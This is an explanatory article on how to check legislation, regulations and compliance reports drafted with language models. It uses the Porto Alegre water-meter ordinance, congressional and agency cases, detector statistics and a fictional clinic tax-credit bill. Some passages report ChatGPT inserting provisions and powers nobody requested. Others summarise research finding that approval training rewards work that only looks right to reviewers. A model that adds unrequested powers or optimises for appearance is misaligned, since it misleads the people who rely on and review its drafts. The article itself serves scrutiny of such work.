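# Verifying AI-drafted legislation, regulations and compliance analyses

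## What is being checked, and against what

Legislators and their staff, lobbyists, government agencies and companies now use language models to write bills, regulations and reports on whether someone complies with the law. A language model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that writes text by predicting it from a prompt. Verification means establishing that a stated property of a text holds, by comparison with a source, by proof or by test. The property must be stated because a legal text has many, and some are much harder to check than others. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that a cited statute exists, but it may take years after enactment to find out whether a new tax credit does what its sponsor hoped.

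### Bills and statutes

A bill is a proposed law, and a statute is a bill that has completed the legislature's procedure. In the US Congress, only a member can introduce a bill. Members and their staff usually take the idea first to legislative counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers who draft and revise bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual path from there. The bill goes to a committee, which may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The House and Senate must agree to identical text. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

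The text of a bill can change often during this procedure, which makes it harder to review. A committee chair can bring a new draft to the markup instead of the referred bill, the committee can substitute a new text, and the two chambers can rewrite the bill again when reconciling their versions. A bill can also advance without a hearing. Because any check applies to only one version of the text, someone has to repeat it when the wording changes.

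Lawmakers mostly use language models before legislation is introduced. In 2023 the California congressman Ted Lieu used ChatGPT to generate what he called the first federal legislation written by AI, as Katie McQue recounts in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* It was a resolution expressing support for Congress's focus on AI, so its exact wording mattered little. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes two more consequential uses from the same year. Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold wrote a bill to regulate AI models with ChatGPT's help, and its third section assigns any errors to the human authors. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, the city council adopted an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

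Everyday use is more modest and probably more important. Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House, told McQue that she uses language models to summarise bills, compare how other states protect the data they hold, and suggest revisions to particular provisions. Another person then reads the result. News From The States reported in 2026 that Kent Roe, a South Dakota legislator, uses the chatbot Grok to improve his proposals but has not drafted a bill from scratch with it. He compares the practice to the old habit of borrowing text from other states and interest groups. The comparison is partly fair, because legislatures have always received text of uncertain quality from outside.

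Congressional staff and outside groups draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT and send them to the House's legislative counsel, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which relays Politico's reporting. Politico knew of no entirely AI-written bill that had been put to a vote in either chamber. This is weak evidence that there were none, since one staffer told Politico that people who use AI tend not to talk about it.

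NPR reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (2026) that the Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees its cybersecurity, allows staff to use three chat interfaces: Microsoft Copilot Chat, Gemini Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise. The sergeant at arms has not authorised agents such as Claude Code or Codex, which carry out tasks on their own. The permitted tools may not access Senate drives or email by themselves. An aide who wants a model to compare a draft with the office's earlier work must therefore supply the documents, while lobbyists face no such restriction.

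### Regulations

Statutes often leave details to regulations, which are binding rules that an agency or minister makes under a power given by a statute. A US agency must not exceed its statutory authority or violate the Constitution (Office of the Federal Register, *The Rulemaking Process*, 2013), so a reviewer can always check a regulation against its parent statute.

Within that limit, regulations have the force and effect of law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure for making them. An agency follows it unless its own statute provides another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. The agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, lists this notice among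 the minimum requirements. The public then comments. The agency must consider the relevant comments and address them when it publishes the final rule, according to the General Services Administration.

In Britain such rules are called delegated legislation. According to the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, delegated legislation makes up most of the United Kingdom's general public law and, unlike an Act of Parliament, is open to judicial review. Parliament's scrutiny committees examine much of it. Some, such as the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, look only for legal and technical defects, while the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee considers the policy's merits.

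Agencies have begun to use models in the drafting stage of this procedure. The US Transportation Department plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, ProPublica reported in January 2026. Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered all state agencies to use a platform from the start-up Vulcan Technologies in a drive to cut regulation by a third. McQue describes the platform as a searchable collection of laws, regulations and court decisions that can also draft legal text with supporting citations. Members of the public can also use models to write comments on proposed rules. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries that machine-written comments, which an agency also has to read, will bury those from people whom a rule really affects.

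### Compliance analyses

A compliance analysis is a report on whether a product, organisation or document meets the legal requirements that apply to it. A company may write one about itself, or a regulator may write one about the company. The report applies an interpretation of the law to a set of facts. The interpretation, the facts or the application can be wrong, so the reviewer needs the company's records as well as the statute.

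Much of this work suits a language model. Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* notes that many duties under the European Union's AI Act consist of processing information, such as compiling details of a system's design and intended purpose, summarising its training data, and writing instructions for users. The article quotes the law professor Paul Ohm, who expects automation to drive the cost of compliance to near zero if modest predictions about AI come true. Automation helps less with some other duties, because a model can't shorten a compulsory waiting period of several months, and safety testing still relies on people who attack a system by hand to find its faults.

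The article also notes that regulated companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data, and gives this as a reason to automate. It is at least as good a reason to check, because a model that writes a fluent report from outdated records will repeat the outdated information.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that policymakers and analysts also ask commercial models to interpret and score AI legislation. Such a score is a compliance analysis of a law against someone's criteria, so a reviewer should want to see those criteria.

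### The case for AI labour in governance work

Some writers on AI policy want much more of this. Forethought, in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), proposes deliberately speeding up the development of AI tools that could lower the risk of catastrophe, including automated negotiation and systems that verify compliance with treaties. Miles Brundage, in *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*, gives three reasons for optimism. First, companies already use models to monitor misuse and find flaws in software. Second, running a trained model costs far less than training one, so an overseer can use very many copies of an older model to look for problems in a new one. Third, models can advise human decision-makers or mediate between them. Brundage claims only that the help will be "more than zero", and he calls the advising and mediating uses quite speculative. Lawfare makes the stronger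 claim that AI will be "indispensable" in making, administering and complying with regulation.

All of these hopes depend on someone being able to tell good output from bad. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines this problem in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It separates crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically flawed. Training a model on human approval rewards work that looks right to the judges, so the mistakes that remain are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Models may also make mistakes unlike human ones, and copies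 that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.

The argument is about alignment research, and it applies to law only in part. Bowkis and colleagues hold that iteration corrects undetected errors in most fields, but that alignment is special because one bad assessment could be catastrophic. Law does have iteration, since courts strike down regulations and legislatures amend statutes, but the correction comes after people have paid the tax or lost the benefit. The point about shared mistakes applies almost fully. Brundage's many copies help when a reviewer can recognise the right answer once one of them finds it, but when nobody can, a thousand copies of one model may be little more informative than one. Forethought concedes much of this point by asking for robust schemes to evaluate how well a system does each task.

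### What settles each property

Legal texts raise some questions that have clear-cut answers and others that require judgment, often in the same sentence. It helps to group the properties of a text by what would settle whether the text has them.

Comparison with a fixed source can settle some questions, such as whether a cited section exists or a quotation matches the original. The typical failure is the hallucinated citation, in which a language model cites a source that does not exist or misrepresents a real one. Confirming that a source exists is easier than confirming what it says, which requires the reviewer to read it. A pincite (the page or paragraph to which the citation points) helps the reviewer find the passage, but lawyers sometimes disagree about how to interpret it. The source also needs a date because legislatures keep changing statutes.

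Other properties can be settled by reasoning, provided that a second person can inspect the steps. Suppose one clause of a by-law bans all vehicles from a park and another requires the ranger to patrol the park by car. The ranger cannot obey both, and a reader can see this without waiting for a court case. Formalisation, which means translating legal text into logic or code that a computer can test, lets a machine check far more combinations of clauses than a person would. The translation is the weak point, because someone has to decide that "vehicle" includes the ranger's car, and the proof of a conflict is sound only if that decision is right.

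The remaining properties, which include loopholes, disputed meanings and a law's effects on money and behaviour, remain unsettled until people act on the text, courts rule on it or events overtake it. A loophole is a way to satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, as when an owner bricks up windows to avoid a window tax. A meaning is disputed when two careful readers can each defend a different reading, and it stays disputed until a court chooses between them. A reviewer can search for such problems before enactment and will often find some. Unlike checking every citation against its source, however, this search has no definite end, because a reviewer who finds no loopholes may not have thought of them.

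### Recall and precision

Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to McQue that trained people and language models should both check draft legislation for errors so that their results can be compared. The comparison requires both recall, the share of real defects that a check finds, and precision, the share of reported defects that are real.

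A hypothetical draft has 100 citations, 10 of which are wrong. A check flags 12 citations, of which 8 are wrong and 4 are correct.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{8}{10} = 80\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 67\%$$

Suppose 10 of a draft's 100 citations are wrong, and a check flags eight of those along with four correct ones. Its recall is 80%, and the two wrong citations it missed stay in the draft. Its precision is about 67%, and someone has to spend time clearing the four correct citations. Neither figure means much alone, because a check that flags all 100 citations has perfect recall but a precision of 10%.

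Error rates are also given as false negative and false positive rates, which are easy to misread. Under a model clause published in Lawfare, a ban on exporting certain neural networks takes effect only once an automated system can identify the covered networks with false negative and false positive rates of at most 1% each (the figures are placeholders). The false negative rate is the share of covered networks that the system misses, so 1% means a recall of 99%. The false positive rate is the share of uncovered networks that it wrongly flags, so precision also depends on how many uncovered networks there are. If 10 of 1,000 networks are covered, a system with both rates at 1% correctly flags 9.9 on average and wrongly flags 1% of the other 990, which is also 9.9, so half of its flags are wrong. Similarly, a system that checks a long, mostly sound bill can have a low false positive rate even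 if many of its flags are wrong.

Measuring recall also requires knowing how many defects there are. Testers can plant wrong citations in a draft and count how many a check finds. But nobody has a complete list of the loopholes in a real statute, so a recall figure for a loophole search covers only the loopholes the testers knew about.

### The specimen bill

The bill below and the Employment Act it refers to are fictional. The bill is an example for trying out each kind of check, and its sponsor wants to support small clinics. Comparison can expose some of the bill's defects and reasoning can expose others, but some might appear only once clinics, officials and courts had begun to use it.

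> **Small Clinics Tax Credit Bill**
>
> **Clause 1.** In this Act, "clinic" means a health facility with fewer than 50 employees; "employee" has the meaning in section 12 of the Employment Act; and "State" means each of the 50 States.
>
> **Clause 2.** Each clinic receives a tax credit of $20,000 a year.
>
> **Clause 3.** A clinic must submit a report within 30 days of the end of the year and must attach an auditor's certificate to it. An auditor may not issue the certificate before the 45th day after the end of the year.
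>
> **Clause 4.** The credit covers care for patients or children referred by a public agency.
>
> **Clause 5.** The Secretary may amend this Act by regulation.

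## Finding out whether AI wrote a draft

The wording of the Small Clinics Tax Credit Bill alone doesn't show whether a person or a language model wrote it. A reviewer still has reason to ask, because language models tend to make mistakes in particular places. Wade Ballou, who led the House's drafting office until 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether money should be treated as a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, according to The Next Web. Another person who works with the office gave the example of a bill that defines a state as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations. The Small Clinics bill contains that definition in clause 1 and a tax credit in clause 2. People make both mistakes too, but a reviewer who knew that a model had written the bill would check those two clauses first.

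Voters may also want to know whether AI wrote a draft because they care who does the thinking. "Your constituents aren't electing Claude or ChatGPT," the Kansas legislator Nick Hoheisel says in The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). This concern would remain even if every clause were flawless.

"AI wrote it" can mean that a model determined what a law does, put someone else's decision into words, or only corrected the spelling. The best-documented case combines the first two.

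### The Porto Alegre ordinance

Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had heard for months from residents whom the city had charged to replace stolen water meters, according to The Brasilians, a bilingual newspaper. In June 2023 he asked ChatGPT for a law to stop this. His request was 289 characters long, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). He specified a municipal law, originating with the council and not the executive, that would ban the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters.

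GPT-3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced, produced eight articles and a justification. According to the Porto Alegre City Council's record, the text went into the council's electronic filing system unaltered on 7 June. The justification broke off mid-sentence because the model had reached its length limit. The council's legislative drafting section reported that the text was incomplete, and on 21 June Rosário's office sent a new version with a shorter justification, also from ChatGPT. Two days later the section announced that it had corrected the spelling and improved the drafting.

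The record sets the two versions side by side. In translation and slightly condensed, they compare as follows.

| ChatGPT's draft | The drafting section's revision |
|---|---|
| 1. The department may not charge the property owner for replacing a stolen meter. | The department may not charge the user of the service. The rule becomes article 20-A of an existing law of 1987. |
| 2. The department replaces the meter and pays for it. | The department bears the full cost of installing and maintaining the new one. |
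| 3. The owner must report the theft immediately. | The user must report it immediately. |
| 4. The department has 30 days from the report to replace the meter. | Kept. |
| 5. If it misses the deadline, the owner pays no water bills for the time without a meter. | If it misses the deadline, it may not charge for periods in which nobody measured consumption. |
| 6. The department may charge for the meter if it proves that the owner neglected adequate security. | The department may charge only if it proves such neglect by the user. |
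| 7. The department may issue supplementary rules. | Deleted. |
| 8. The law takes effect on publication. | Kept. |

Some of these changes are substantive. ChatGPT had written a free-standing law, and the drafters moved its content into the statute where a lawyer would look for it. They also replaced "owner" with "user", which matters to a tenant who pays the water bill. They did not change the justification, which still referred to owners.

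The drafters kept the model's policy choices. Rosário had asked only for a ban on the charge. The duty to report, the 30-day deadline, the waiver of bills and the exception for negligence all came from ChatGPT. Global Voices reports that he liked the waiver and kept it "even though it wasn't mine". The exception deserved more suspicion, because it works against the purpose of the law. Thieves were taking meters from front yards, and a department that wants to charge for a replacement can now argue that the yard lacked "adequate" security, a term the text doesn't define.

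The council approved the measure unanimously in October, and Rosário revealed its origin only after the mayor had signed it. If he had revealed it earlier, he told the Associated Press in a story carried by Fox News, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". He said he wanted to start a debate. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, found the episode strange and called it "a dangerous precedent", but conceded that no law forbade it. He feared that more complex laws would be made the same way.

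Porto Alegre offers little evidence about contested bills. According to To Vima, Rosário deliberately picked a boring law that he expected to pass easily. Nobody on the council had a motive to read a water-meter bill with hostility, whereas a tax bill would have met lobbyists for both sides. The council's drafters had also reworked almost every line by the time of the vote, so Fox News was stretching when it called the ordinance "written entirely by ChatGPT". Most of the decisions in it still came from ChatGPT.

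### Stray text and unread rules in Congress

In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida disclosed AI use by accident. She had proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would move Defense Department resources to the southwestern border. The Advocate (2026) reports that John Hudson, a Washington Post reporter, noticed a time of day followed by the words "Claude responded" in the published summary and posted the line on 24 June. A staffer had copied a chatbot's answer into the summary along with its timestamp.

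Luna replied that her staff had used AI to check the spelling and grammar of the summary but had not used it on the amendment. The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill* quotes that reply, but its headline claims far more than she acknowledged. The stray line proves that Claude handled the summary, but it doesn't show how the amendment was written. The few words before the timestamp look like the end of what the staffer had typed, but they are too garbled to reveal the request.

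Luna also claimed more broadly that "NO legislation is ever drafted with AI", because all House bill text comes from the legislative counsel's office. That is wrong about how drafts begin. A Republican aide says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report, that he writes appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot. Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that was voted on in either chamber, but a bill that took its main ideas and half its sentences from a model could pass both chambers without contradicting that finding. The Porto Alegre ordinance would not count as entirely AI-written either, since human drafters revised the text.

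House guidance allows staff to use a model to help write a bill but not to finalise legislation, and it bars them from entering constituents' personal information. In theory, a staffer who breaks the rules can lose access to the tools, be fired, or even be fined or imprisoned. Washington Post reporters asked more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, and none knew of a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone. Most of the staff they interviewed didn't know the rules. Detection depends largely on people reporting their colleagues or themselves.

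Some offices do more on their own. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan lets her staff use AI to streamline work but not to generate final products. She requires training, and her office carries out unannounced spot checks. Many state legislatures have no AI policy. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota senator without full-time staff, uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation, and says she now recognizes chatbot-written speeches when she hears them. She may well be right about some of them, but she has no way to count the AI-written speeches that don't sound like a chatbot.

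### What the agencies have announced

Government agencies have been more open about their intentions, at least internally. In December 2025 the US Transportation Department showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft regulations, according to accounts obtained by ProPublica. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. At a later meeting the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule from Gemini. "We want good enough," he said, according to the meeting notes. He wanted the department to take 30 days to get from an idea to a draft ready for the White House office that reviews regulations.

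No published test supports the figure of 80% to 90%, and the demonstration gives a reason to doubt what it measures. Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one staffer recalled that it appeared to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the only part that would be binding. Most of such a notice is preamble, where the agency explains itself, so a model could write nearly all the words and still leave out the rule. A court that wants to know whether an agency reasoned its way to a rule will look first at the preamble, much of which the presenter dismissed as "word salad".

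The stated check is that staff will correct the output, which one employee described as proofreading a machine product. In principle the timetable allows for this, since a draft takes only 20 minutes of the 30 days, but the department is short of people. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern do the rulemaking.

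The results of this are hard to see from outside. A staffer told ProPublica in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. The department has since revised its internal procedures for issuing rulemaking documents, effective 27 May (US Department of Transportation, 2026), so a reviewer needs the new version to know which steps a draft should have gone through. In August, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) described a different use that the department had declared in its AI plans, in which AI agents sort public comments on proposed rules and detect their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to classify whether each commenter supports a rule, opposes it or is neutral.

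Other agencies use models to decide what to remove. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and also drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). In Virginia, Vulcan's platform scans existing regulations and guidance for ways to streamline them, as McQue describes. Governor Youngkin's target of a one-third cut measures how much text is removed, which is easy to count, but not whether the right text was removed. McQue also reported that the company named the US Department of Education as a user. Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, denied this in a comment under her article but did not deny the work for Virginia.

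These uses are hard to detect from the text of a rule. If a model recommends repealing a safety rule and an official agrees, the official may write the repeal in a single sentence. If a model misreads 400 objections as neutral, people can write the entire final rule and still base it on the model's mistake. A reviewer therefore has to ask what the agency used AI for.

### Disclosure, logs and detectors

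The easiest way to learn whether AI wrote a draft is for its author to say so, and some do. Kent Roe told The Economist that he asks Grok for a "constitutional stress test" of proposed legislation. But the authors with the most to disclose have the least reason to do so. Rosário believed that his bill would have failed if he had disclosed AI's role, and congressional staff who use AI also tend to keep quiet about it. A reviewer can therefore believe a statement that AI helped, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that it didn't.

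If disclosure were compulsory, drafters could not choose whether to reveal that they used AI. McQue found no regulation that limits the use of AI in writing laws or requires a human drafter, though some courts impose disclosure duties on lawyers. Ascher points out in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that federal agencies could use AI at many stages of rulemaking. A disclosure rule that covered only drafting would therefore miss much of that use. The campaign group Public Citizen cites ACUS in support of disclosure, but in the advice it quotes, ACUS says only that agencies "might prioritize transparency" to legitimise their systems or to help others review them.

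It is hard to decide how much AI use an office should have to disclose. If a spelling check counts, nearly every office will tick the box and it will stop being informative. If spelling checks are exempt, an office can describe a heavy rewrite as one, and nobody can show otherwise without the record of its conversation with the AI.

A drafting log can show how AI was used in a draft by recording the prompts, the model and its version, each output, and the edits people made afterwards. Porto Alegre's record comes close to this. It shows that ChatGPT wrote articles 3 to 7 without being asked for them, which a declaration that "this bill was written with ChatGPT" would have left out. It also lets people get credit for their corrections. But a log covers only the tools that feed into it. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences partly to keep its work inside one system, where keeping records is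 at least possible, but one Republican aide has loaded years of his messages into a personal Claude account. Lobbyists' conversations with chatbots are even harder to record. Someone who wants to hide a prompt can also retype the chatbot's answer into the draft.

Statistical detectors need no cooperation from the author, which is their attraction. Many of them rely on how predictable a text is to a language model. A common measure is perplexity. For a text of $n$ words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

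$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the words before it. (Models actually work with fragments of words, which changes nothing here.) If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Text from a language model tends to score low because the model favours probable words. Other detectors are themselves trained models that learn to separate labelled samples of human and machine writing.

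The first method works poorly on legislation because drafters make it predictable on purpose, reusing the same formulas so that courts will read them in the same way. Article 8 of ChatGPT's draft put the Porto Alegre law into effect on the date of its publication. The council's drafters used the same sentence, changing only "law" to "complementary law", and no one could tell by analyzing that sentence whether a person or the machine wrote it. The method works even less well on short texts. Clause 2 of the specimen bill has ten words, counting the dollar amount as one, and half of them could hardly be anything else.

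An error rate measured on student essays or news articles is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on bills. A legislature could get a more relevant rate by running a detector on statutes from before ChatGPT's release in 2022, when practically every flag would be a false alarm. This test may overstate false alarms, because models were probably trained on those statutes, which will make them look more predictable than a new bill by the same human drafters. New drafts written by counsel under observation would be better, though more expensive to collect.

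Suppose that 200 of 1,000 bills contain substantial machine text, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 180 bills correctly and 40 wrongly, and misses 20. The flags would be quite useful for deciding which bills to read again, since a false alarm takes an hour or two of somebody's time. But they would be terrible grounds for accusing members of hiding something, because 40 of the accusations would be false. Even the 180 correct flags wouldn't show whether the policy came from the model or the model was only used to tidy the grammar.

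### Whether origin should matter at all

Rosário defended ChatGPT much as Roe defends Grok, arguing that councillors routinely copy other cities' laws and that the model does the same in its own way. Law professor Ryan Calo similarly told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them. On this view, a reviewer should judge the text regardless of who or what wrote it, because authorship doesn't change whether a citation is correct or a clause is sound.

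Whether AI wrote a draft matters only because reviewers don't have time to read every clause carefully, and the House's drafting office is already short of hours. Careless writing usually helps reviewers spot a careless intern's bill, but it is a less reliable clue in AI text because a model's mistakes come in the same confident prose as everything else. Cary Coglianese warned in McQue's article that the speed and polish of AI drafting may seduce policymakers into trusting it.

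If a clause was copied from another city's law, a reviewer can look up that law and call the city to ask how it worked out. A clause that a model such as ChatGPT has blended from many sources has no single original, so nobody can look up its history.

Models may also favor different policies. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six model families (DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, Elephant Alpha, Z-AI, Gemini and Mistral) draft a constitution for an imagined community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one family played all the characters in a debate, and the sessions produced 627 clauses. The families agreed on a common core, such as due process, but otherwise differed considerably. Half of Z-AI's clauses concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% of GPT-OSS's. This task is very different from drafting a tax credit, the test included no Claude model, and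 GPT-OSS is weaker than OpenAI's current models. Still, the results make it plausible that two offices using the same prompt with different chatbots would get different policies, which neither office would notice from its own draft.

The argument that a draft's origin doesn't matter if the text is sound is even weaker for regulations than for statutes, because how a rule was written can affect whether it is lawful. A legislature may pass a statute for bad reasons or none, but a US agency must engage in reasoned decision-making. Lee quotes Hans van Oostrom, an AI specialist at the University of Florida, who says it is generally not possible to understand how most current systems reach their conclusions. If officials decided on the rule and used a model to write up their reasons, the agency can still defend it. If the model also supplied the reasons, a well-worded preamble may describe deliberation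 that never took place.

For these reasons, it helps to know a draft's origin in some detail, and a simple yes or no is becoming less useful. A survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported by The Economist, found that 44% of state legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% the year before. Not all of that is drafting, but if the trend continues, the answer will soon be "yes" for most drafts. It is more useful for a reviewer to know which provisions nobody requested. Suppose a log of the specimen bill showed that its sponsor had asked only for a tax credit for small clinics, and that the model had added clause 5, which lets the Secretary amend the Act by regulation. The reviewer should then begin with clause 5. ChatGPT also added a power nobody had requested, though a much milder one, when it gave Porto Alegre's water department a power in article 7,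 which the council's drafters struck out.

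## What legislative counsel and scrutiny committees catch

Porto Alegre's drafters reworked almost every line that ChatGPT wrote, and legislative counsel have long treated outside text in much the same way. In the US House of Representatives, the Office of the Legislative Counsel does this work. In April 2025, its head, Warren Burke, told the subcommittee that handles its budget that the office helps members achieve "clear, faithful, and coherent expressions of legislative policies" (*Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). A careful outsider can judge clarity and coherence from the text alone, but the office must find out what the member wanted before it can judge whether the text is faithful.

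### How a drafting office turns an idea into text

Legislative counsel start with instructions, which a staffer may bring as one sentence, a memo, a lobbyist's draft or several pages from a chatbot. Suppose the instruction behind the specimen bill was to give small clinics a tax credit of $20,000 a year. The request goes to lawyers who specialise in that field, and they don't start drafting immediately.

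Legislative counsel asks questions because an instruction to give small clinics a tax credit settles very little. Which tax does the credit reduce? What does a clinic get if it opens in November? If it grows from 49 employees to 50 in June, does it lose the whole year's credit or half of it? Staffers often have to take such questions back to the member, who may never have thought about them. Counsel doesn't advise on whether small clinics deserve the money, but a good question can still change the policy. A member who hears that one extra hire could cost a clinic $20,000 may prefer a credit that shrinks gradually.

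This stage works badly when the client doesn't know what counsel needs. Ballou (2024), who then led the office, told a House subcommittee that clients who understand drafting can better supply the information a clear text requires. More than 400 House staffers had completed the office's in-person course during that Congress. Burke says that most of the teaching happens in drafting sessions, where staff and lawyers work on a text together, and that an excessive workload leaves too little time for them.

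After getting the answers, the lawyer decides whether the credit belongs in a new Act or in the existing tax code, looks for terms that the law already defines, and adds details that the instruction leaves unstated, such as how a clinic claims the money and from which year. A bill that amends an existing law must identify exactly which words it strikes and which it inserts.

Counsel then cross-checks the draft. They make sure that the bill uses each term it defines, trace every internal reference to its target, and look up every section of existing law that the bill cites. House lawyers have comparison software for part of this work. The draft goes back to the staffer, perhaps several times, and each new answer can require changes to a clause that looked finished.

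An office with enough people will also have a second lawyer read the draft. It helps that this lawyer wasn't at the meetings and has to rely on the text, because a judge won't have been there either. The first lawyer may overlook a problem with the two deadlines in clause 3 because they remember what a staffer said about them.

State legislatures keep some version of this process for AI drafts. John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's legislative research council, told The Economist that lawyers, editors and researchers still oversee bills that members draft with AI's help. Some members also try to check the output first. Kent Roe, a South Dakota legislator who uses Grok, occasionally runs a prompt ten or even a hundred times to find the right answer. This will filter out random errors, but if the model has learned a rule wrongly, it may give the same wrong answer every time. A lawyer who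 learned the rule elsewhere has a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

### "Each of the 50 States"

Clause 1 of the specimen bill contains the narrow definition of "State" that can leave out Washington DC and tribal nations. Counsel doing the cross-check would probably notice first that the bill never uses the word again. Clause 2 gives the credit to each clinic, and clause 1 defines a clinic by the size of its staff. Neither the credit nor the definition of a clinic refers to location.

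As the bill stands, the definition has no effect, and a clinic in Washington gets its $20,000. Counsel shouldn't just delete the definition, because an unused definition suggests that a clause is missing. The sponsor may have wanted to limit the credit to clinics "located in a State". Or a model may have added the definition because so many federal bills have one. Only the staffer can settle this, but the staffer may not know the answer if a model wrote the definition.

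If the sponsor does want a geographical limit, the next question is whom it should leave out. The District of Columbia isn't a state, and neither are Puerto Rico, Guam and the other territories. Washington residents pay federal income tax like anyone else, and it is hard to see why a sponsor who cares about small clinics would exclude the ones there. The Internal Revenue Code, the main federal tax statute, treats the District as a state wherever its provisions need that to work. A sponsor who put the credit into the Code without a special definition of "state" would probably have avoided the problem.

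Tribal nations are a harder case, because "State" can refer to a place or to a government. A clinic on a reservation in Arizona is in one of the 50 states, so a limit to clinics "located in a State" would not exclude it. But clause 4 covers children "referred by a public agency", and counsel may well ask which agencies count. If the staffer answers "state agencies" and counsel writes "an agency of a State", the credit would no longer cover care for children referred by a tribal health department, which is not an agency of any of the 50 states. It would also no longer cover care for children referred by Washington, D.C.'s health department.

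Counsel might offer the sponsor this instead:

> "State" means each of the 50 States, the District of Columbia and each territory of the United States.
>
> "Public agency" means an agency of the United States, a State, a local government or an Indian tribe.

This is better, but it determines who benefits, so it is more than a correction. It may also help less than it appears to, because a clinic in Puerto Rico mostly pays the island's own income tax and might have no federal tax for the credit to reduce.

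### Five ways to help a clinic with $20,000

Ballou's example of AI's weakness is the choice between a credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. The choice affects more than the label, as some invented figures show. One clinic is a corporation with a taxable profit of $60,000, so it owes $12,600 at the federal rate of 21%. A second clinic is a charity that owes no income tax.

| What the bill provides | How it works | Gain to the company | Gain to the charity |
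|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable credit of $20,000 | Reduces the tax, but not below zero | $12,600 | Nothing |
| Refundable credit of $20,000 | Reduces the tax and pays out the rest | $20,000 | $20,000, if charities may claim it |
| Deduction of $20,000 | Reduces the taxable profit | $4,200 | Nothing |
| Exclusion of $20,000 | Leaves that much income out of the taxable profit | $4,200 | Nothing |
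| Taxable grant of $20,000 | Pays cash, on which the company owes tax | $15,800 | $20,000 |

Under clause 2, each clinic "receives a tax credit of $20,000 a year". "Receives" suggests that the clinic gets the money however much tax it owes, but many tax credits only reduce the tax owed. A charity that treats poor patients, quite possibly the kind of clinic the sponsor had in mind, may owe no tax, so it would get either the full $20,000 or nothing, depending on the kind of credit. Proofreading won't find this problem because the clause reads well either way. A tax lawyer finds it because they know both kinds of credit exist and ask which one the sponsor wants.

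The published examples don't support a claim as broad as that of Daniel Schuman, who runs the nonprofit American Governance Institute and told Politico that AI is "not capable of drafting legislation that you would want to enact into law". The accounts name Claude and ChatGPT but not the versions or the prompts. A staffer who asks for "a tax credit for small clinics" hasn't given a model or a lawyer enough detail to make the right drafting choices. The lawyer will ask for more, and a current model might too if the staffer told it to, but an office that wants a bill quickly has little reason to invite questions.

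Wrong references to statutes are the other common fault. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the House office, called them "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system", according to The Next Web. A wrong section number in a memo wastes the reader's time, but a bill changes the law through its references, so a wrong number there can strike the wrong sentence from a statute.

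### Whether repair takes longer than a fresh draft

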